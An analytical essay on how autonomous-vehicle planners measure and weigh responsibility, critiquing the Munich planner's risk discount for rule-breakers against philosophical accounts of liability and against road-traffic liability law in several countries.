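A self-driving vehicle can also use counterfactual responsibility to predict what other drivers will do. *Interpretable Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles via Counterfactual Responsibility* (Hsu, Leung and colleagues, 2023) defines responsibility as how much a road user takes other people's welfare into account, and estimates it by counterfactual reasoning. The estimates are sorted into levels and built into a prediction model, so that a person can see what kind of behaviour a forecast is based on. Remy and colleagues describe a forecasting model of this kind that separates "safety responsibility" from "courtesy responsibility".

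Hsu and colleagues adapted an existing prediction model and tested it in simulation on the nuScenes recordings. They report that its forecasts were interpretable and accurate, and that the responsibility levels were also useful for analysing traffic afterwards.

Their definition is closer to social value orientation, or how much a driver considers others, than to causation. A considerate driver can still leave a cyclist with nowhere to go, and a driver can make room by accident without considering the cyclist at all. Knowing how considerate a driver is may well be more useful for predicting the next few seconds, but it would be little help in determining who caused a crash.

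### CARGO: excess risk compared with a safer policy

Teng, Li and Huang (2026), in *CARGO*, use a counterfactual measure to train automated cars that merge from a slip road onto a main road. Their alternative is a somewhat safer version of how the car already drives, so nobody has to prescribe a move for each situation. A simplified account of the calculation is:

1. The car has five possible actions: changing lanes to the left or right, speeding up, slowing down and keeping its speed. For each one, a generative model produces eight short predictions of what could happen to the car itself and to each of the others.
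2. Another model scores the danger in each prediction. The average of the two worst scores is the action's tail risk.
3. The program builds a safer reference policy by multiplying the current probability of each action by e^(−tail risk) and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.
4. The car's responsibility is the amount by which the tail risk of its actual action exceeds the average under the reference policy. If the action was safer than that average, responsibility is 0.

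The program does the last step separately for each affected car, so extra care towards one can't cancel out a danger to another. It also gives more weight to cars that the first car seems to influence strongly.

Suppose a car can either speed up, with a tail risk of 3, or slow down, with a tail risk of 1, and everyone affected faces the same risk. If the car currently does each half the time, the reference policy speeds up 12 per cent of the time and has an average risk of 1.24. Speeding up therefore has an excess risk of 3 − 1.24 = 1.76.

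This result depends on the car's habits. If the car currently speeds up 99 per cent of the time, the reference policy still speeds up 93 per cent of the time and has an average risk of 2.86, so the same action has an excess risk of only 0.14. That may be acceptable in training, where the policy can only change a little at a time. It would be perverse as a judgement about responsibility, because a car that was almost always reckless would be less responsible for each reckless act.

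CARGO uses responsibility only during training, and the finished cars drive without calculating it. When a proposed policy comes too close to the safety limits, the training program requires the more responsible cars to reduce risk more.

Teng and colleagues tested the system in simulated traffic. Light traffic had two or three automated cars and as many human-driven ones, and heavy traffic had four or five of each. A drive counted as a success if every car on the slip road merged and no car crashed. They compared CARGO with seven other methods, six of which also learn from experience. They also tested a version of CARGO that assigned equal responsibility to all the automated cars.

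| Traffic | Result | CARGO | Equal responsibility | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Success | 88.0% | 59.3% | 83.3% |
| Light | Crash | 2.0% | 7.0% | 2.3% |
| Medium | Success | 50.7% | 49.7% | 48.3% |
| Medium | Crash | 2.7% | 5.3% | 5.7% |
| Heavy | Success | 31.0% | 13.0% | 18.7% |
| Heavy | Crash | 4.7% | 6.7% | 10.7% |

There were 300 test drives at each density. In heavy traffic, CARGO crashed in 14 of them and the best other method in 32. In light traffic, the counts were 6 and 7. However, in 64 per cent of CARGO's drives in heavy traffic, there was no crash but at least one car failed to merge.

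The version with equal responsibility is the most informative comparison, because it changes only the allocation. Its average speed in heavy traffic was 13.9 m/s, compared with 22.0 m/s for the full system. Separate responsibility scores seem to help mainly by letting the program correct the cars that create danger without slowing the rest. In medium traffic, the separate scores hardly changed the success rate but halved the number of crashes.

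These results show that unequal corrections work better, but not that the cars with high scores caused the danger. Cars braking for the same traffic jam, for example, can appear to influence each other. Teng and colleagues tested this with three simulated vehicles, in which B sometimes copied A, C sometimes copied B, and all three shared a hidden preference. When B and C copied 20 per cent of the time, CARGO detected both real influences and almost no false ones. At 10 per cent, it still detected the real ones more than 90 per cent of the time, but it detected a nonexistent influence of A on C 68 per cent of the time. A false link like this could inflate A's responsibility if the risk predictions contained the same mistake.

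### What a single moment leaves out

Unlike a γ learned by a neural network, a FeAR score comes with an explicit causal claim that people can check, which is a clear advantage. Anyone who disputes a score of 0.17 can look at which option the driver removed and argue about whether the prescribed move was the right comparison.

But the comparison covers only one moment, and its result depends on which move is prescribed. In the earlier example, an automated vehicle brakes for a child while another car follows close behind. Its responsibility score is 0 if the prescribed move is to brake for pedestrians, but if the prescribed move is to keep going, braking takes options away from the driver behind and makes the automated vehicle partly responsible for a rear-end collision. Someone therefore has to decide that the vehicle was right to brake before the calculation can give the sensible answer.

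The short gap doesn't count against the driver behind, because it is part of the starting position. If the prescribed move is to brake as hard as possible and the driver does so, the score is 0, even after a mile of tailgating. An analyst could also score the earlier moments when the driver closed the gap, but would then need a rule for weighing them against the final moment, and FeAR doesn't provide one.

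FeAR also assumes perfect information. A driver who pulls out in front of a cyclist hidden by a van gets the same score as one who saw the cyclist. George and colleagues accept this limit and leave knowledge and motives to other methods. Chockler and Halpern define a separate measure of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations the person thought possible, weighted by how likely the person thought each one was. If the driver believed there was a 10 per cent chance of a cyclist behind the van, and would be fully responsible for hitting one, the degree of blame would be 0.1.

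People take intentions into account as well. In three experiments on how people judge someone who helps or hinders another, Wu found that a model combining causes with inferred intentions matched their judgements best. In some of the scenarios, one person influenced another only by signalling an intention, as drivers do when they indicate. A driver who indicates left and then goes straight on may lead another driver to pull out into their path, but indicating removes none of the other driver's feasible moves, so it doesn't affect the FeAR score.

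## Whether moral responsibility justifies counting a person's risk for less

A responsibility factor of 0.5 makes the Munich planner count only half of a person's risk in its average. The planner can assign this factor when someone has broken a traffic rule. But people usually hold someone morally responsible only if other conditions are also met, and sensors can't measure most of those.

### Three people who step into the road

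Geisslinger and colleagues take the idea of the discount partly from philosophy. Kauppinen (2020), in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, argues that people who create a dangerous situation can lose some of their claim to protection, but only if they are morally responsible for the danger. Kauppinen's conditions for responsibility are close to those of Porter and colleagues. Besides causing the danger, a person must have acted voluntarily, been in a position to know the risk, and had an alternative. Kauppinen adds that the alternative must not have placed an unreasonable burden on that person or others.

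Suppose three pedestrians step into the road at the same illegal crossing point and at the same speed. One is an adult looking at a phone, one is a four-year-old chasing a ball, and one is an adult running from an attacker.

| | Adult with phone | Small child | Person fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused the danger | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the attacker |
| Acted voluntarily | Yes | To some extent | Yes, under threat |
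| Could have known the risk | Yes | No | Yes |
| Had a reasonable alternative | Yes | None the child could recognise | No |
| Morally responsible | Yes | No | No |
| Planner's factor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The adult with the phone may not have thought about traffic, but could easily have looked up. Kauppinen doesn't discuss children, though the knowledge condition seems to excuse a child who is too young to understand traffic. The person fleeing knows the danger but runs because staying would be worse. For this reason, Kauppinen excuses people who run into the road to escape a terrorist attack.

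The planner gives all three the same factor because all three have left their legal reachable set in the same way.

Exempting children would be an obvious improvement, but the planner would have to estimate age. The requirements that Geisslinger collected from ethics guidelines and legislation prohibit treating people differently by age or gender. They are presumably meant to stop a vehicle from valuing some lives above others, so using age only to restore a child's full protection might be acceptable. However, Hölzer (2025) writes in *Enter Technico* that current systems can't reliably detect a person's age, and that small people are harder to detect. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote the article as a doctoral researcher.

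### What a degree of blame takes into account

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turn several of these conditions into a number. They compare what a person did with each alternative:

degree of blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost) / N.

Here δ is how much more likely the bad outcome was with the action than with the alternative, or zero if it was no more likely. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost the person. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and a larger N gives cost less influence. If there are several alternatives, the highest result counts.

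Suppose that stepping into the road raises the probability of a collision from 0 to 0.3, and that N is 10. Waiting would delay the adult with the phone by a few seconds, a cost of, say, 1 unit, so the adult's degree of blameworthiness is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Staying on the pavement might have a cost of 9 units for the person fleeing, whose degree of blameworthiness would then be 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03.

The child's result depends on whose probabilities go into δ. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge a drunk driver by the probability a reasonable person would have given to an accident, even if the driver sincerely believed one was unlikely. The same standard prevents the adult with the phone from escaping blame by not thinking about cars. If nobody could expect a four-year-old to see any risk, δ is 0 and so is the blame. Whoever applies the formula has to make that judgement, as well as choose N.

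The planner's factor reflects whether someone has broken a rule, how heavy their vehicle is, and perhaps how serious the violation was. It doesn't include what alternatives the person had, how burdensome each would have been, how likely each was to end in a collision, or what the person should have known.

It also leaves out intention, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define separately. Roughly, people intend an outcome if they would have acted differently had their action not affected it. Unlike the adult with the phone, a teenager who steps out to stop a self-driving car intends the braking, because stepping out would be pointless if it didn't make the car brake.

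### Fairness to people who did not create the danger

In Kauppinen's main example, three students race each other home from a party, jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver can't stop in time, so she must either hit the students or steer onto the footpath and hit a man walking back to work. Minimising total harm would mean hitting the man. Kauppinen thinks this would be wrong, because the students' recklessness is the only reason anyone has to be hit.

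He then changes one detail, so that three marathon runners follow misleading signs off the closed course and jump over a barrier in front of a car. They have caused the same kind of danger, but they had good reason to believe there was no traffic. Their claim to protection is as strong as that of the man on the footpath, so the driver should save the larger number.

The two cases involve different kinds of luck. The students took a gamble and lost, while the runners had bad luck they couldn't have foreseen. Kauppinen considers it unfair to shift the harm from a gamble onto someone who had no part in it.

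Kauppinen calls the students liable to harm, meaning that they have lost the right not to bear this particular risk and so are not wronged if it falls on them. The argument doesn't depend on their deserving to be hurt, and someone can be liable without being blameworthy. A careful driver whose car suddenly goes out of control has done nothing wrong, but is liable to a low degree because they chose to drive knowing that cars sometimes injure people.

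Kauppinen also sketches a defence based on the philosopher T.M. Scanlon's contractualism, which tests a proposed rule by whether anyone could reasonably reject it. Everyone has some objection to a rule that might direct a serious risk towards them. The students' objection is weaker than the pedestrian's because they could easily have avoided the situation.

This is a strong argument for treating the students and the man on the footpath differently, but it doesn't support discounting the risk to the marathon runners, the child or the person fleeing.

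Geisslinger finds some support for the factor in the German ethics commission's position that a vehicle must not sacrifice uninvolved people. Geisslinger interprets involvement as responsibility for the risk, but the child chasing the ball is involved in the danger without being responsible for it.

### Where the factor departs from the argument

Even with perfect information about responsibility, the factor would not do what Kauppinen recommends. The examples below omit the planner's equality and maximin terms.

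If everyone in the truck's path faces the same risk in the students' case, three students with a factor r count as 3(1 − r) people, and the man on the footpath counts as one. A planner would spare the man only if r were above 2/3. With a factor of 0.5, the students count as 1.5 people and the truck hits the man. With ten students, the factor would have to exceed 0.9 to spare him. Kauppinen gives liability priority over minimising harm, whereas a discount still minimises harm but gives less weight to harm to the people responsible. Some people may prefer the discount because it doesn't allow an unlimited number of careless people to die for one careful person.

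The rule check can also hold the wrong person responsible. Kauppinen imagines two people who push a third into the path of a car. The driver should direct the risk towards the pushers if possible. But the pushers are standing legally on the pavement, and their victim is in the road. A planner that used legal reachable sets would discount the victim's risk and count the pushers' in full.

A more common problem is that the discount applies even when nobody else's safety is at stake. Suppose the adult with the phone steps out and the vehicle can brake hard or gently. Both options pass the check against the maximum acceptable risk, only the pedestrian is in danger, and risk has a weight of 100.

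| | Brake hard | Brake gently |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's risk | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| Discomfort and lost progress | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Total cost without discount | **0.7** | 0.8 |
| Total cost with a factor of 0.5 | 0.6 | **0.5** |

The discount triples the pedestrian's risk to give the passengers a smoother ride. Kauppinen's argument can't justify this, because it concerns accidents in which someone has to bear a risk and the only choice is who. Geisslinger seems to intend the same limit, writing that the aim is to consider responsibility "in the event of a tradeoff in risk distribution", but the formula doesn't include it.

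A designer could add one by applying the factor only when no trajectory passes every check and the planner compares them on risk alone. If the pedestrian is the only person at risk, the factor then makes no difference, because halving every risk leaves the trajectories in the same order. It can still affect the choice if avoiding the pedestrian means endangering someone else.

The argument also applies to the people inside the vehicle. Kauppinen describes a well-maintained self-driving car that goes out of control and can either hit a woman sunbathing in a park or crash into a ravine with its user. The user has done nothing blameworthy, but chose a form of transport that foreseeably puts others at risk. Kauppinen concludes that, by default, the car should direct the greater share of the risk towards the user.

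The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argue instead that someone whose self-driving car crashes did nothing different from other users and was simply unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck removes blame but not liability. If Kauppinen is right, a planner that discounts the risk to careless pedestrians should also discount the risk to its own passengers, as the Munich planner's small factor for mass might do.

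### A small fault can decide everything

A factor proportionate to the fault can still have disproportionate consequences. Suppose a planner must choose between two trajectories. One puts a risk of 0.04 on a pedestrian who has taken one step off the kerb too early, and the other puts the same risk on a pedestrian who is still on the pavement. A factor of only 0.05 for the first pedestrian lowers the cost of the first trajectory to 0.038, while the second stays at 0.040, so the planner puts the whole risk on the first pedestrian every time.

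Kauppinen wants the distribution of risk to reflect each person's degree of liability, and suggests a lottery for cases in which two people can't share the risk. In the sunbathing example, the car might steer towards the ravine with probability 4/5 and towards the woman with probability 1/5. A self-driving car could easily run such a lottery, but the result would be hard to explain to the woman's family.

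Geisslinger considered random choice as a principle for distributing risk but rejected it because the planner would sometimes pass over the trajectory it had calculated to be best, which would be even harder to justify. Without random choice, however, a very small factor can have the same effect as a large one whenever two trajectories are close in cost, so the severity of the fault matters much less than what else happens to be on the road.

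### Punishment without a hearing

Geisslinger reads the discount more positively, as a responsibility to avoid a collision, but this doesn't fully answer the charge that the discount is a punishment. The reading is based on right of way, and a give-way rule only covers what people should do before they enter the junction. It doesn't allow everyone else to take less care to avoid hitting a driver who has failed to give way. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, for instance, a driver with priority must still brake for one who has pulled out. Geisslinger leaves open how a planner should treat people who have already broken a rule, although the factor for rule-breaking applies to those people.

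Kauppinen's distinction between liability and desert answers the objection better. Shifting an unavoidable risk is meant to protect someone else, and the harm to the responsible person is a side effect, whereas punishment is aimed at the offender. This defence works only if someone else becomes safer. In the braking example nobody does, so the objection succeeds against the formula as it stands. It is weaker against a version that applies only when one person's safety conflicts with another's.

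That version would still take protection away from people without giving them a hearing. A court can ask why a person ran into the road, but the planner makes a new decision ten times a second, using only what its sensors can detect. Geisslinger gives the example of a vehicle that may be reacting appropriately to another one outside the ego vehicle's sensor range. The planner can then wrongly treat the first vehicle's driver as responsible for the danger. Similarly, a pedestrian might step off the kerb to avoid an e-scooter hidden behind a parked van.

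Kauppinen, whose argument the Munich team cites for the discount, thinks that people are fairly good at judging such situations, although they make mistakes. They can often tell a cyclist who assumes that everyone will give way from one who hasn't noticed them. Kauppinen thinks present and near-future vehicles can't do this, and concludes that programming them to shift risk according to responsibility doesn't seem feasible.

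Kauppinen asks only for something close to human judgement, not perfection, and accepts that society might tolerate some unjust injuries if self-driving vehicles prevented enough others. Another possibility is to have people take over the driving where there are many pedestrians, which Kauppinen expects would probably cause more accidents overall but save some innocent people.

Geisslinger and colleagues agree that moral responsibility can be extremely complex to determine. They argue that an algorithm can only use the information that is technically available, and that the lack of a perfect solution shouldn't stop engineers from starting to include ethics in the software. This is a reasonable defence of an imperfect planner but a weaker defence of the responsibility factor, because the same planner can run with every factor set to zero. It would then give some careless people more protection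 than Kauppinen thinks they are owed, but it would never reduce a child's protection by mistake.

Geisslinger is more cautious in a later dissertation, calling it "still unclear" how far this way of assigning responsibility is reasonable. Franziska Poszler, who worked on the planner with Geisslinger, has since proposed another decision model. *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (Poszler, 2024) discusses responsibility together with the protection of vulnerable road users and lists value-laden terms that still need a technical definition.

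### Deterring people who exploit cautious vehicles

The Munich team's other reason for the discount is deterrence. If pedestrians know that a self-driving vehicle will always stop, some may walk out in front of it on purpose. Geisslinger and colleagues say that considering responsibility can help prevent this, but they provide no evidence. Kauppinen mentions a similar argument in a footnote, that people would have less reason to avoid creating dangerous situations if they followed a moral code that ignored responsibility for risk.

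A discount can only deter people who know about it and take it into account. The child can't do that, the person fleeing has a more urgent danger to worry about, and the adult with the phone isn't weighing the risk. The discount could therefore deter only people who deliberately exploit the vehicle's caution.

Even they would have to notice a difference. In the braking example, the discount raises the pedestrian's risk from 0.002 to 0.006, a change nobody at the kerb could perceive. A manufacturer could program vehicles to brake visibly later for people who cross illegally, but this would endanger everyone who steps out by mistake and would probably frighten people crossing legally too.

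The threat is also out of proportion to the offence. Someone who stops a self-driving car for fun mainly delays its passengers, although hard braking can endanger them and the traffic behind. A fine would address the same behaviour without making an injury more likely, and would let the person explain what happened.

### Kirchmair and Paulo, and the case for braking

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) is a critical comment on the planner, published in the same journal. Its references include two well-known books from opposite sides of a dispute in medical ethics. The book by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress bases decisions on a short list of moral principles, while the one by Bernard Gert and colleagues belongs to a tradition that criticises such lists for lacking a theory to connect the principles.

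That criticism fits the responsibility factor well. In Kauppinen's account, liability concerns rights, and rights limit what anyone may do to reduce total harm. The planner instead uses liability to adjust its calculation of total harm, so rights no longer limit what it may do to reduce that total. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) reports similar concerns about ethical planners in general, including how designers choose ethical principles and resolve conflicts between them.

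Paulo and Kirchmair developed their own approach in a 2025 book, *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. According to Hölzer, they consider a policy better supported the more closely it fits both public preferences and established moral theories, and they use human rights to decide unclear cases. For example, they appeal to the right to equal treatment to reject favouring the young, because surveys and moral theories are divided on age.

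This method's implications for a responsibility discount are less clear. A ban on discrimination protects people from unequal treatment because of who they are, whereas the discount depends on what they have done. The right to life protects rule-breakers, but it also protects the people who would bear the risk instead. Hölzer makes the more general criticism that human rights may rule out some policies without identifying a single correct one.

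Hölzer's own proposal avoids most judgements about responsibility. It would have the vehicle brake rather than swerve in an imminent crash, because swerving adds risks that the vehicle can't reliably predict. Hölzer also considers it ethically questionable to weigh the lives of law-abiding people against those of people whose unlawful actions caused the danger. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping already allows a vehicle to swerve only if swerving is at least as safe for everyone as braking and doesn't cause a collision with anyone else.

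Braking in a straight line gives the result Kauppinen wants in the students' case, because the man on the footpath is safe. It gives the wrong result for the marathon runners, who are as innocent as the man but outnumber him. It also does nothing for the person who was pushed. But it never gives a pedestrian less protection because of a mistaken judgement about their behaviour. The vehicle would brake as hard as it could for all three people in the first table.

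### Whether people want rule-breakers to have less protection

The Moral Machine, the largest survey on this subject, was an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. It collected 40 million responses from 233 countries and territories. According to Hölzer, the preference for sparing people who obeyed the law was as prominent as the preference for sparing the young.

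But participants had to choose one side or the other. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray ran a much smaller study, with fewer than 1,000 participants, in which people could also choose to treat both sides equally. The extra option changed many of the results. The share who preferred to save people of high social status fell from 79.7 to 12.7 per cent, and 61.1 per cent wanted the car to treat people of all ages equally.

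The preference for the law-abiding weakened much less when equal treatment was an option, and 53.1 per cent still wanted the car to spare people who had followed the rules. The margin of error for a sample of this size is at least 3 percentage points, so opinion may be almost evenly divided. But people clearly treat breaking a rule differently from being old or poor, as Kauppinen's argument would predict.

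Researchers disagree about how this compares with the wish to save as many people as possible. Paulo and Kirchmair report that 81.6 per cent of Bigman and Gray's participants still preferred to save the larger group, and treat this as perhaps the most important finding in their book. Hölzer reads the study's supplementary data as showing that 81.6 per cent chose equal treatment and only 17.9 per cent chose the larger group. If Hölzer is right, more participants wanted to favour rule-followers than wanted to favour the larger group. Paulo and Kirchmair don't discuss the preference for the law-abiding.

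These surveys can't supply a value for the factor, because respondents chose between deaths, whereas a planner mostly deals with small differences in probability. Someone who would save a law-abiding pedestrian over a careless one might still object to a car that braked more gently for the careless one.

Geisslinger has sketched a question that comes closer to what the planner needs. A pedestrian crosses on a red light and is fully responsible for a possible collision, while the self-driving vehicle's occupants bear no responsibility. Participants choose between five ways of dividing the risk, and the total risk falls as they move more of it from the pedestrian to the occupants. Their answers would show how much extra total risk they would accept to protect the occupants, who did nothing wrong. Asking the same question about a small child, and about someone running from an attacker, would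 show whether participants object to the violation itself or to the carelessness behind it.

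## How law allocates responsibility for a crash, compared with the planner's number

Crossing on red may reduce the compensation a pedestrian receives after being hit by a car, sometimes to nothing. This reduction is the closest thing in law to the Munich planner's responsibility factor. But it applies to money after the crash, when both sides have had a chance to explain themselves, and doesn't entitle the driver to take less care beforehand.

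### Negligence and the cost of taking care

In English-speaking countries, the usual ground for claiming compensation is negligence. The injured person has to show that the other person had a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that there is damage to compensate. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is an attempt to define in advance what the duty of care requires.

In a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test for a breach as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

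B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. If the precaution would only make the harm less likely, P is the reduction in probability.

Suppose a self-driving shuttle full of standing passengers approaches a pedestrian crossing on red. Braking early would lower the probability of a collision from 10 in a million to 1 in a million, and a collision would cause a loss of €2 million. Braking early therefore prevents an expected loss of 0.000009 × €2,000,000 = €18. If the passengers' delay and discomfort are worth €12, failing to brake early is negligent.

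A planner that valued harm and discomfort in the same way would also brake early. With a responsibility factor of 0.5, however, it would count the expected loss as €9 and choose the negligent option of carrying on.

The pedestrian's behaviour affects the Hand formula through the probability of a collision. While the pedestrian waits at the kerb, a collision is unlikely and the driver can do little more than watch. Once the pedestrian steps out, the probability rises and the driver has to take more care. The responsibility factor has the opposite effect, because the planner gives the pedestrian's risk less weight when it predicts a violation.

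Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, propose using the formula to judge self-driving cars after a crash. In one of their examples, a speeding car on a quiet street hits a child who is running after a ball. A reasonable car would have stopped abruptly, at a cost of 37,000 instead of 9,000, so the burden is 28,000. The expected loss is

0.60 × 1,869,000 (death) + 0.25 × 162,000 (serious injury) + 0.15 × 7,100 (no accident) = 1,162,965.

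This is far more than the burden, so the car should have stopped. In their second example, the car is keeping to the speed limit on a busy highway. If it stopped abruptly, the vehicle behind would hit it, which raises the burden to 1,878,000. The expected loss is 868,190, so the car would not be liable for carrying on.

The weak point of this method is the burden, which depends partly on the real car's estimate of its costs. If the car underestimated the cost of carrying on, the burden of stopping would seem greater, so bad design could make it slightly easier to escape liability.

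### Breaking a rule and being liable

Breaking a specific traffic rule is neither sufficient nor necessary for liability. A driver with an expired licence who is hit from behind while waiting at a red light has broken a rule but is not liable, because the expired licence didn't cause the crash. A driver can also be liable without breaking any rule that an engineer could easily write as a formula, for example by passing a group of playing children at exactly the speed limit.

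In California, a person can break a law and still not be found at fault for an injury. Under section 669 of the Evidence Code, a court presumes that a person was careless if they broke a law, the violation caused the injury, and the law was meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of injury. The person can rebut the presumption by showing that they did what a sensible person who wanted to obey the law would have done, as someone running from an attacker probably could. A child can rebut it by showing that they were as careful as children of the same maturity and ability usually are.

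The Munich planner's rule check covers only the first part of this test. It looks for a violation that would put the person at the point of collision, but gives the person no way to rebut the result.

### Sharing the loss

In California, a court divides the loss according to fault. If a pedestrian loses $100,000 and is 70 per cent at fault, the driver pays $30,000. A driver who was not at fault pays nothing.

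Under strict liability, a person who operates something dangerous pays for the harm it does, even if nobody was careless. Germany applies this to the keeper of a motor vehicle, usually the owner. Section 7 of the *Road Traffic Act*, in the German justice ministry's English version, requires the keeper to compensate anyone the vehicle injures, except in cases of force majeure, such as a natural disaster. Section 9 allows the compensation to be reduced if the injured person was partly at fault. The driver is also liable unless they show that they were not at fault.

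This system needs little change for vehicles without a driver, since the keeper's liability never depended on the driver's fault. The 2021 version of the Act caps the keeper's liability for deaths and injuries in one accident at €5 million, or €10 million if the vehicle was driving itself.

If two motor vehicles collide, section 17 divides the loss between the keepers mainly according to how far each vehicle caused it. A measure of causal responsibility such as feasible action-space reduction would be more useful for dividing this loss than for deciding how carefully to avoid a pedestrian.

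### One crash under four laws

Suppose a car approaches a crossing on green, within the speed limit, and hits a pedestrian who has walked out on red. A careful driver brakes as soon as possible but can't stop in time. A distracted driver brakes a second too late and would otherwise have stopped. The table shows how much of the loss the pedestrian can recover.

| | Adult, careful driver | Adult, distracted driver | Child of eight, careful driver | Child of eight, distracted driver |
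|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Probably nothing | Part | All | All |
| Netherlands | At least half, or nothing in a case of force majeure | At least half | All | All |
| France | All | All | All | All |
| California | Nothing | The driver's share of fault | Nothing | The driver's share, or all if the child was careful enough for their age |
| Planner's factor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In Germany, the vehicle's keeper is liable to the adult in principle. But the Bundesgerichtshof, the country's highest civil court, explains in *Schadensersatz nach unfallbedingter Kollision eines Fahrzeugs mit Fußgänger* (2023) that this liability can disappear if the injured person's grossly unlawful behaviour was the main cause of the crash. Whether the driver was also at fault matters in weighing the two sides.

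Under section 828 of the German Civil Code, children under ten are not responsible for harm they cause in accidents with motor vehicles unless they cause it intentionally. Courts also apply this rule when a child claims compensation, so the vehicle's keeper can't reduce the amount because the child was careless. The exemption is meant for the particular dangers of motor traffic. In a judgment translated by the University of Texas School of Law, the exemption did not protect a child whose skateboard hit a stationary car, and the child had to pay for the damage.

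The age limit can decide the whole claim. DGUV (2010), the umbrella association of German accident insurers, reports that a boy ran into the road from behind a stationary lorry seven days after his tenth birthday. A car travelling at no more than 40 km/h hit him, and the driver could not have avoided the collision. The first court awarded 40 per cent of the medical costs, but the appeal court in Hamm awarded nothing because it considered the boy's fault especially serious even for his age. If the crash had happened eight days earlier, when he was still nine, his fault would not have counted. DGUV also reports a 2012 judgment from Karlsruhe that a child's fault outweighs the keeper's liability only in exceptional cases.

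**Netherlands.** Under Article 185 of the Dutch road traffic act, the vehicle's owner or keeper must pay unless the accident was due to force majeure, according to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. This exception is narrow, according to *Spoorboekje artikel 185 WVW* (2013), a guide for insurers from the Verbond van Verzekeraars. The motorist must be free of any blame, and the other person's mistake must have been so unlikely that the motorist didn't need to allow for it. In 1996, the Dutch Supreme Court accepted force majeure for a bus driver who hit a cyclist while travelling at 35 km/h. The cyclist had ridden through a red light from behind another bus.

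Otherwise, people aged 14 or over are compensated for at least half of their loss. Younger children are compensated for all of it, even if the motorist could prove force majeure against an adult. Neither rule applies to people who acted intentionally or with recklessness close to intent.

France's Badinter law (*Loi n° 85-677 du 5 juillet 1985*) protects pedestrians most. Neither force majeure nor a third person's act is a defence. The pedestrian's own fault counts only if it was inexcusable and the sole cause of the accident. Even in that case, people under 16 or over 70, and people with a severe disability, receive full compensation for their injuries unless they deliberately sought the harm.

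French courts rarely find a fault inexcusable. They did not do so even when a drunk person crouched in the middle of a traffic lane on a foggy night, a case cited by Ménagé, Allegret-Pilot and colleagues (2026) in *Proposition de loi visant à l'exclusion de l'indemnisation des spectateurs de rodéos*, a bill to deny compensation to people who go to watch illegal street racing. A driver's own fault, by contrast, can reduce the driver's compensation.

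In California, a careful driver is not negligent and owes the child no damages, however young the child is. If the driver was distracted, the court compares the child's behaviour with that of other children of the same maturity. A child under five can't be at fault.

### Why the share is not a responsibility factor

An adult pedestrian hit while crossing in front of a careful driver would lose the entire compensation claim in Germany but keep all of it in France. A planner that based its responsibility factor on these outcomes would have to give full weight to a pedestrian in Strasbourg and almost none to one across the German border in Kehl.

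Even within one country, the share of a loss that the motorist must pay may depend on who is claiming. Dutch insurers reclaiming their costs from the motorist can't rely on the 50 and 100 per cent rules. If the motorist's share of the cause is 30 per cent, an adult pedestrian still receives at least half of their own loss, but the pedestrian's health insurer may recover only about 30 per cent of the treatment costs.

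A more basic difficulty is that the pedestrian's share of responsibility depends on how carefully the vehicle drove. In Germany, an adult pedestrian is likely to lose the whole claim only if the driver did everything right. A vehicle that braked late because it had discounted the pedestrian's risk would not meet that condition, which would weaken the legal justification for the discount.

The planner's factor for mass also differs from strict liability, to which its designers compare it. Under Dutch law, a vehicle's mass and speed can increase what the motorist pays but never reduce it. A planner that copied this rule would give more weight to the cyclist's risk, whereas the Munich planner gives less weight to the lorry driver's.

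The explanatory memorandum to an earlier Dutch bill, published by the Tweede Kamer, argues that a cyclist who makes a mistake and hits another cyclist usually suffers little harm, but that the same mistake in front of a car can be far more serious. The bill therefore made motorists pay for the extra harm, which was possible only because they must have insurance. A planner's decision determines who gets injured, rather than how insurance spreads the cost of an injury over thousands of people.

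### What drivers may expect of others

The legal reachable set closely resembles the reliance principle in German law. Road users who obey the rules may expect others to do the same, unless something they can see suggests otherwise. For example, a driver doesn't normally have to expect an adult on the pavement to step out just in front of the car.

The 2023 judgment of the Bundesgerichtshof shows a limit to this expectation. A man ran across a two-lane bridge at night, from the driver's left, and the car hit him in its own lane. The lower court held that the driver could expect him to stop at the centre line and only had to react once he had crossed it, when it was too late to brake. The Bundesgerichtshof disagreed because the man was running and showed no sign of having seen the car. It held that the driver, who was assumed to have had a clear view, should have anticipated that the man might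 keep going.

An expert estimated the man's speed at 12 to 18 km/h. The road was about 12.5 m wide, so he would have reached the middle in roughly 1.3 to 1.9 seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 17 to 26 m in that time.

In terms of reachable sets, the driver could not remove the far side of the road from the man's set just because the man had a duty to give way. CommonRoad's prediction tool drops an assumption once it detects a violation, but the court's test is stricter, since a driver must react as soon as there is reason to doubt that someone will obey the rule. Drivers who are breaking the rules themselves can't rely on the principle in the same way, but a road user's legal reachable set usually doesn't depend on whether the ego vehicle is driving lawfully.

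The driver had to allow for the man's mistake, but the man could still be at fault, and he himself claimed only half of his loss. German law thus separates what a driver must expect from who was at fault, which supports giving a planner one set for caution and another for responsibility.

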